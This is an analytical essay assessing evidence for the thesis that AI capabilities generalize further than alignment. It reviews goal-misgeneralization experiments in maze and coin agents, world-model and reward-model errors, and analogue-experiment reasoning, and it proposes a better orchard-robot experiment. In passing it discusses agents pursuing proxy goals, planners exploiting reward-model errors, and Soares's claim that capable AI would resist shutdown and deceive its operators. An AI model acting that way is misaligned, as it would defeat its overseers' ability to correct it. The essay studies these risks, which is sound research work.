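Suppose the apple robot's grip succeeds half the time, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. A correct model predicts success half the time. Its average of 0.5 is right, but its predictions have a variance of 0.25, so its loss is 0.25. A model that always predicts some state worth 0.5 has a loss of 0. Training will therefore favour a model in which every grip half succeeds, although a real grip either succeeds or fails.

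One can correct this loss by drawing several predictions and subtracting an estimate of their variance. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that MuZero's loss can produce a wrong value function even when the stochastic transition model is perfect, because it pulls together the values of different states that might follow from the same state.

This flaw doesn't explain He and colleagues' results, because their agents had deterministic models and played deterministic games, a combination for which Voelcker and colleagues find no such bias. But in an environment with randomness, a researcher could easily mistake a fault in the loss for a failure to generalize.

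Agents that plan by first imagining a state to aim for have a related weakness. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that most of them trust their imagined targets even when those targets are impossible to reach. Adding a learned check of whether a target is feasible significantly improved several kinds of agent. Persistently heading for an impossible state is a failure of capability, because the agent lacks knowledge of what can happen, though an observer might think it had acquired a strange goal.

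### Learned rewards in new scenes

Reward models can also fail when an agent's behaviour changes, as happened with the frozen Atari reward model that Leike and colleagues describe. But neither that experiment nor the one on MuZero shows whether transition models or reward models are more fragile, because neither measured transition and reward errors separately under the same change in behaviour.

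*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied reward in new *scenes*. It trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as picking up a vegetable and placing it on a plate, and compared four sources of reward. One was a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's true state. Another was a small separate network that estimates the rule's reward from camera images. A third was a small extra output that estimates the same reward from the world model's internal representation.

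The fourth source uses world models instead of a hand-written reward. One model takes the first camera image and a written instruction, and generates an image of the finished task. The robot gets more reward the more its view resembles that image, plus a bonus when a second model predicts that the task is done.

Tang and colleagues plotted all four rewards along one successful attempt in a scene that was not in the training data. The hand-written rule and the generated image both worked well. The output attached to the world model did worse, and the separate network did worst. The paper gives curves but no error figures, and a single attempt is very little evidence.

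They think the worst result occurred because the separate network hadn't trained on the new scene, whereas the world models had learned from a large and varied collection of scenes. The ranking could therefore reflect how much data each reward source was trained on, so it doesn't show whether reward is harder to generalize than transitions.

The reward based on a generated image suggests that knowledge of what a finished task looks like can carry over to new scenes, as Millidge would expect. But the output attached to the world model did not generalize as well, even though it is the kind of small addition to a large network that he cites as evidence.

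A successful attempt also can't reveal a proxy, because the proxy and the intended objective agree whenever the robot does the right thing. Suppose the apple robot's world model generated an image of a crate full of red apples. A crate of red but unripe apples would match the image almost perfectly in every orchard, so the reward would generalize very well to new scenes and still be wrong. To detect this, researchers would need to score attempts that look successful but aren't.

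Training a new policy on each reward is a more demanding test, since the policy might find such cases by itself. Tang and colleagues trained policies this way on the pick-and-place task. The generated image produced the highest success rate, and both rewards that imitated the hand-written rule did far worse than the rule itself. However, the researchers attribute the generated image's advantage partly to practice in more environments.

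The same difference affects their main results. OpenVLA, a large pretrained robot policy, succeeded at picking and placing objects in new scenes 84.1% of the time after training in the world model, compared with 54.5% after training in the simulator. But the policy trained in the world model had trained in additional scenes. It is also unclear how new the test scenes were, because Tang and colleagues describe them in one place as containing unseen objects and in another as new combinations of familiar objects and containers.

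### Critics and unfamiliar actions

A critic faces the same shift in behaviour as the other two models. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and set aside 5% of its experience for testing. The researchers then returned the simulator to the test states and let the agent's current policy choose the actions. The critic's error was larger on the test set than on its training data, and larger still on the newly chosen actions. Because the original and new actions were tested from the same states, the extra error must come from the change in behaviour.

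This matters because the critic trains on its own estimates for those actions. The critic increasingly overestimated values as the number of training updates per step rose from 1 to 16. Voelcker and colleagues made training more stable by replacing 5% of each batch with transitions from a learned world model.

They had expected the world model to generalize better than the critic because training pushes the policy toward actions that the critic overrates, whereas the world model's errors don't depend on that process. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement of the two errors. It also wouldn't apply to a planner like PlaNet, which searches directly through its transition and reward models and can exploit errors in both.

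Some critics may fail because the calculation is too hard for them. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict whether a language model would solve a maths problem, given part of its solution. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and accuracy varied sharply between random seeds. Critics that reasoned in text before estimating improved more with size and varied less. All of these critics had learned to predict the same quantity, but a researcher who found such disagreement between retrained agents might suspect that their goals differed.

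### Scoring the five predictions

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Score | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward errors cost more than transition errors as the shift grows | Planners with the right goal failed more often at handling objects in new ways | Weakly against item 22; neutral on item 21 | Thin training coverage; harder tasks |
| Retrained agents agree about transitions and disagree about reward | Two transition models fitted the cube task equally well and then differed on a new goal | Weakly against | The networks had different designs |
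| Reward errors amount to another goal | None that described the errors | Untested | |
| More training of the same kind helps transitions more | MuZero's model stayed unreliable for unlikely actions as training went on | Weakly against | The training data became less varied |
| Experience after the shift repairs transitions but not reward | MuZero's model was most accurate about its current policy | Neutral | True rewards kept arriving too |

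For the first prediction, Nam and colleagues provide only one side of the comparison. When the agent had to handle objects, it often did badly even with the right goal, so item 21's condition was not met. The condition was met when the agent only had to move freely, but there was no learned reward model to fail. A large loss due to transitions still counts somewhat against item 22. The score would be more definite if a reward model had stayed sound under the same shift.

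These results depend on the choice of shifts as much as those of the coin experiments, which set out to separate a goal from its proxy. Nam and colleagues chose goals that would lead to rare combinations of states and actions, for which a transition model has the least data. Their experiments make predictions look fragile, while the coin experiments make goals look fragile, so neither set can show which fails more often under shifts that weren't chosen to expose either weakness.

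The evidence on the second prediction comes from two of the predictors that received the true state. They had similar errors on the ordinary cube task (0.000056 and 0.000045), but succeeded in 95% and 58% of Cube-Hop episodes, respectively. This resembles D'Amour and colleagues' underspecified epidemic models, although the two predictors differed in design and not just in random seed. There was also no reward model to compare them with.

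On the fourth prediction, He and colleagues found that the link between unlikely actions and large errors seemed to become clearer with more training. They suggest this happened because the agent's behaviour became more predictable, which would have left fewer unusual actions to learn from. Janner and colleagues' transition model, by contrast, handled unfamiliar behaviour better when it had more data. More training may help a transition model only if the agent keeps trying different things. None of these studies tracked a reward model's errors for comparison.

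The agents that He and colleagues saved during training also provide evidence on the fifth prediction. Each agent's model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage of training, as one would expect if new experience keeps correcting the model as behaviour changes. This fits Yudkowsky's view of beliefs. But MuZero also received the true reward at every step, and the study measured accuracy by predicted reward, so the same experience may have corrected the model's transitions, its rewards or both.

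## Whether reinforcement-learning experiments can bear on the thesis

Better experiments on planners could fill most of the gaps in these scores, but it isn't obvious how much they would settle. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about AI that can master bioengineering, and a simulated mouse looking for cheese may be too different from such an AI to be informative. Critics could raise at least four objections to using such experiments as evidence. Some imply that the existing results make the thesis look stronger than it is, and others that they make it look weaker.

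### Small agents have not started to generalize far

Item 21 applies only once capabilities "start to generalize far", and an agent that learned to cross one set of mazes and can now cross another has hardly generalized far. Byrnes calls the arguments on both sides "as yet untested" even by language models, because language models don't yet do open-ended learning on their own. If language models are too early to test these arguments, an agent trained to balance a pole on a cart certainly is too.

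However, whether small agents are relevant to a claim about much more capable ones depends on the reason for the claim, and Yudkowsky's reason is very general. He expects the same pattern from any "outer optimization loop" on the order of natural selection or gradient descent, a process that shapes a system by repeatedly favouring whatever does well. Gradient descent also shaped the cheese-seeking mouse. If the environment corrects false beliefs and nothing corrects wrong goals, the mouse should show some trace of this. A defender of the thesis can argue that the trace would be faint in such a small agent, but can't consistently rely on a general law of optimization while treating every existing product of optimization as irrelevant.

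Small agents can't test Soares's further claim that growing competence breaks alignment by giving a system reasons to resist shutdown. An experimenter can put an off switch in a maze, but the agent can evade it only in ways the maze allows, so the experiment contains nothing like an AI that thinks of a new way to deceive its operators.

The value of these experiments also depends on how suddenly capabilities start to generalize far. If this happened within a single training run, experiments on weaker systems might not reveal it beforehand. Byrnes thinks that's possible but would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years, which he expects people to waste. A commenter on his review thought that if progress is continuous, a left turn is unlikely to come without warning. If the transition is gradual, researchers could learn something by repeating an experiment on larger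 and larger systems and watching how the result changes.

### Experimenters chose shifts that would expose a proxy

In CoinRun, the researchers moved the coin but did not change gravity, a choice that makes goals look fragile. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are explicit about this choice. They define a *proxy-distinguishing* shift using α, the proportion of training levels that separate the true goal from the proxy, and β, the larger proportion of levels that do so after deployment. They focus mainly on cases where α is very close to 0, which makes goal misgeneralization a particular risk, and β is very close to 1, which makes it a particular concern.

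Suppose the apple robot loses 80 out of 100 ripe apples in every orchard where redness misleads it, and none elsewhere. Its average loss is 80β, where β is the fraction of new orchards where redness misleads it. If that fraction is 99%, the robot loses about 79 apples per orchard on average, but if it is 1%, the robot loses less than one. The coin and maze experiments measure something like the 80-apple loss. They don't estimate β for the situations that a real AI will meet, and without that estimate we can't say whether wrong goals would cause larger losses than wrong predictions.

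Staged failures are still informative. The coin experiment shows that an agent can keep its skill in a new environment and lose its apparent goal. This was not obvious beforehand, because a single network produces both, and they might have failed together. To find out how often agents lose only the goal, researchers have to choose their tests without regard to the outcome.

Brown and Young came closer to doing this. They tested every possible pair of their 24 objects, so nobody could have picked the pairs that made the agents look worst. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no training goal had. Each agent made 100 attempts at each pair, and the researchers also recorded how often it reached neither object. They eventually tested 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. Any given object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, so most tests included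 nothing that the agent had trained to reach, and neither choice would have been a mistake. The mazes also worked the same way throughout. The study therefore shows how preferences extend to new objects, but not whether they fail sooner than predictions do.

### Capable systems change their own situation

In most of the experiments on coins, mazes and world models, the researchers changed the situation, whereas Byrnes expects advanced AI to keep inventing new options for itself. He illustrates the difference by extending his story about Ev, the demigod who designs humans. Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and she checks on each creation after 5,000 generations. When one surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or the arrival of another species. Less often, a species has changed its own habitat, as when an animal's digging alters the soil over time. Humans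 surprise her most because they keep inventing new options for themselves.

An agent that gets somewhere new by planning has relied on its transition model the whole way, and would probably not have arrived if that model had been badly wrong. Its reward model has had no comparable test. If anything, the search favors plans that the reward model wrongly rates highly. When a researcher simply puts an agent in a strange place, neither model has been tested this way. Shifts imposed from outside may therefore understate the gap that the thesis predicts. If so, Nam and colleagues' finding that planners with the right goal failed on new tasks is weaker evidence against item 22 than it looks.

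Small agents can also change their own surroundings. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent emptied its own forest as it became more skilful. This is closer to the digging animal than to the inventors of ice cream, but researchers could study such cases systematically. For example, they could let an agent keep learning in a world where it can build things, record everything that happens to it, and then train a second agent on the recordings from a different random seed. Both agents would learn from the same data, but only the first would have chosen where to go. If the first agent overrated the places it visited by more than the second did, its planner had probably steered it towards errors in its own reward model.

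A simulated world contains only the inventions its rules allow. Byrnes favours testing AI before deployment but doubts that testing can give much confidence. He points out that he has seen a lot of human behaviour and is still radically uncertain about what future humanity will be like.

### Small agents may lack the concepts that good goals need

Supporters of the opposite thesis could object that small agents are too simple to have the right goal. To want what the grower wants, a robot needs some concept of the grower and of wanting. A maze agent has neither, so it can at best learn something like "go to the top right". On this view, its failure is not evidence about an AI that could represent the intended goal.

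Another commenter on Byrnes's review gives a reason to take this seriously. The commenter says that concepts generalize further than sensory features because that is what concepts are for. Human drives depend on simple sensory signals, such as a sweet taste, and lead people astray when the environment changes. But thoughtful, educated adults also have goals formulated in terms of concepts, and these carry over to new situations much better.

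Small agents are somewhat less primitive than the objection suggests. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. As it runs, the network computes tens of thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. By changing one of them, the researchers could draw the agent to a nearby location of their choice without retraining it. This worked reliably for locations in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere. At least part of the network therefore seems to act as a target that the rest steers towards, which suggests some separation between goal and competence even in an agent with no reward model.

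But a location in a maze is very different from ripeness, and even more different from what the grower wants. The objection therefore seems partly right, and small agents may well acquire worse goals than systems that have learned human concepts from text. The objection doesn't show, though, that an AI with the right concept will use it in its goal. The apple robot might be able to tell exactly which apples are ripe and still pursue red ones.

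Researchers could test this in a small planner by first training its encoder to predict ripeness, using images from orchards where some red apples are unripe. Then they would train the reward model only in orchards where the red apples are the ripe ones. The agent would have the concept of ripeness, but its rewards would fit redness just as well. If the reward model usually relied on ripeness, this would support Millidge's view that reward is easy to learn once the network has a good description of the situation. If it usually relied on redness, the lack of a ripeness concept would not explain the earlier failures.

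Language models already have human concepts, and two OpenAI studies from 2026 tested how far good conduct spreads in them. OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens (word fragments) of documents, and the benefit shrank on tasks less like the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues instead rewarded beneficial behaviour, such as truthfulness and caution, in 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 outside evaluations. When the 5% covered only health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations. Both studies score the conduct of a whole network, so neither isolates components. The second model also got better at science questions and programming, so its conduct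 may have improved because it understood situations better, because its goals changed, or both.

### From small agents to large ones

Experiments on small agents can test the premises about feedback, agreement between retrained agents, and repair, but they can't show how large the effect would be in a far more capable system. A simulated mouse with the wrong goal does no harm beyond missing its cheese. In a more capable system, the size of the effect depends on how many options the system can find, how hard it searches through them, and whether anyone can still correct it.

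Philosophers of science would call this a problem of *external validity*. An experiment has external validity if its result also applies to the wider class of systems that the experimenters care about. Experimenters can sometimes achieve this by recreating the relevant conditions. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) describes researchers who wanted to know how well the iron in the Earth's core conducts heat. They squeezed and heated samples of iron to the pressures and temperatures found inside planets, but nobody can do the equivalent for an AI far more capable than any that exists.

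Physicists face a harder version of the problem with black holes. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off thermal radiation, but it would be far too weak to detect. Some physicists therefore study "dumb holes", fluids that flow faster than sound and so trap sound as black holes trap light. The equations for the two have the same form, and an experimenter has reported the corresponding radiation in a dumb hole made from a Bose–Einstein condensate.

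*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) argues that such a result can't confirm that black holes radiate. To get from the fluid to the black hole, one has to assume that the equations describe the black hole correctly, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to establish. Dardashti and colleagues think the result can provide some confirmation if an uncertain assumption bears on both systems, in this case that physics at extremely high frequencies hardly affects the radiation. A success with the fluid makes this assumption more probable, which makes radiation from black holes more probable too. They agree that the similar equations would provide no support without such a link.

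The corresponding assumption for the thesis is that the same mechanism governs small agents and very capable ones. Crowther and colleagues' objection applies to anyone who takes this for granted. If we instead assign the assumption a probability, we can learn from small agents, but how much we learn depends on that probability, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose you begin with a probability of 0.5 that the thesis is true. After an experiment, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability as

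0.5 × L₁ / (0.5 × L₁ + 0.5 × L₀)

where L₁ is the probability of the result if the thesis is true and L₀ its probability if the thesis is false.

Researchers first stage a failure by moving the coin. They designed the shift to expose a proxy, so the failure was likely in any case. Say that L₁ is 0.95 and L₀ is 0.85:

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.425) ≈ 0.53

The result hardly matters because almost everyone would have expected it. Dardashti and colleagues prove something similar about dumb holes, which are fluid analogues of black holes. Physicists learn less about black holes from an experiment on a dumb hole if they were already more confident about the physics of the fluid.

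Now suppose that the researchers draw their shifts at random and find that reward errors cost more than transition errors. The thesis could easily have failed this test, so the two likelihoods are further apart, say 0.8 and 0.4:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

This calculation assumes that small agents are a good guide to very capable ones. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that they are. In the other 80% of cases, the result has nothing to do with whether the thesis is true of capable systems, so its probability is the same either way. We can use 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. The two likelihoods become

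L₁ = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64

L₀ = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56

and the new probability is

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.28) ≈ 0.53

So doubt about whether the mechanism carries over can make a well-designed experiment as uninformative as the staged one seemed when we ignored that doubt. (The same doubt would reduce the effect of the staged failure to almost nothing.)

Running many more experiments on small agents wouldn't help much. Suppose they made you certain that the mechanism exists in small agents. There would still be only a 20% chance that this tells you about capable systems, and otherwise you would be back at 0.5:

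0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

No number of favourable results could raise your credence above 0.6, and no number of unfavourable ones could lower it below 0.4. Dardashti and colleagues find this kind of *saturation* for dumb holes as well. Each new type of fluid adds some support, but even a very large variety wouldn't make it certain that black holes radiate.

If the mechanism had a 50% chance of carrying over, the upper limit would be 0.75. After a few good experiments on small agents, testing whether the results carry over is therefore more useful than repeating them. AI researchers have an advantage over physicists here because they can build systems of intermediate size.

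### A more informative experiment

The best test would probably use a planner like PlaNet, with the four combinations of learned and true models from the substitution test. A program could generate simulated orchards with twenty adjustable features, such as the slope of the ground, the weight of the fruit and how closely redness tracks ripeness. The researchers would train the agent on a narrow range of each feature, then test it on 200 orchards drawn at random from a wider range, without first checking which ones would mislead it.

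However, the choice of features partly decides the outcome, as when someone lists nineteen physical features and one about fruit. Supporters and opponents of the thesis could each propose half of the list. Copying the variation found in records of real orchards would be better still, because neither side would then choose how often redness misleads, and the experiment would include a realistic β.

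The two models should also start on equal terms. Equally frequent training signals don't guarantee this, because a next state consists of many numbers and a reward is only one. A possible solution is to train each model until its errors reduce the return by the same percentage of what is achievable, say 2%, in new orchards of the *training* kind. If the reward model's errors then reduce the return by a larger percentage than the other model's in the test orchards, the reward model must have extrapolated less well.

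But matching the signals removes part of what the thesis is about, since Yudkowsky's argument depends on beliefs being corrected better than goals. The researchers should therefore also train agents with ordinary, unmatched signals. If reward errors do more harm only in those agents, the quality or quantity of feedback explains the gap, and developers might close it by supplying better rewards. If the gap remains in the matched agents, goals must be harder to extrapolate for some other reason.

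Each version needs many random seeds. Suppose half of all seeds lead to a robot that pursues redness. With 10 seeds, the standard error of the estimated share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16, so a researcher could easily conclude that pursuing redness is rare or nearly universal. With 50 seeds, the standard error is 0.07.

The researchers should also repeat the whole experiment at several scales, for example with networks of 1, 10 and 100 million parameters and correspondingly more data. With 50 seeds at each of three scales, they would train 150 agents for each kind of training signal. Running the four combinations in 200 orchards would take 120,000 tests per kind of signal, none of which requires further training.

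The trend across scales would be the most valuable result. If reward errors did more damage than transition errors in small networks, and the difference grew with each increase in size, it would be more reasonable to expect the same in much larger systems. If the difference shrank, small agents would look like a poor guide to large ones. Neither trend could rule out a sudden change at some higher level of capability, which is what Soares expects.

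Finally, everyone involved should write down their predictions before the results come in, as the team studying the cheese-seeking network did. TurnTrout reports in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that team members each recorded predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias, and he invited readers to do the same before the team published its results. The team had identified four properties of a maze that seemed to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or to the corner. Peli's later re-analysis of the data shows why caution is sensible: it found strong evidence for two of the properties and weak evidence for a third, while the fourth turned out to be a statistical artefact, as the team had suspected.

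For this experiment, supporters and opponents of the thesis should state their predictions as probabilities. Each side would write down how likely every outcome is if the thesis is true and if it is false, and how likely the result is to carry over to far more capable systems. The calculation above requires these numbers, and so far nobody has had to commit to them. If the two sides gave almost the same likelihoods for every outcome, they would know before training any agents that the experiment couldn't settle their disagreement.
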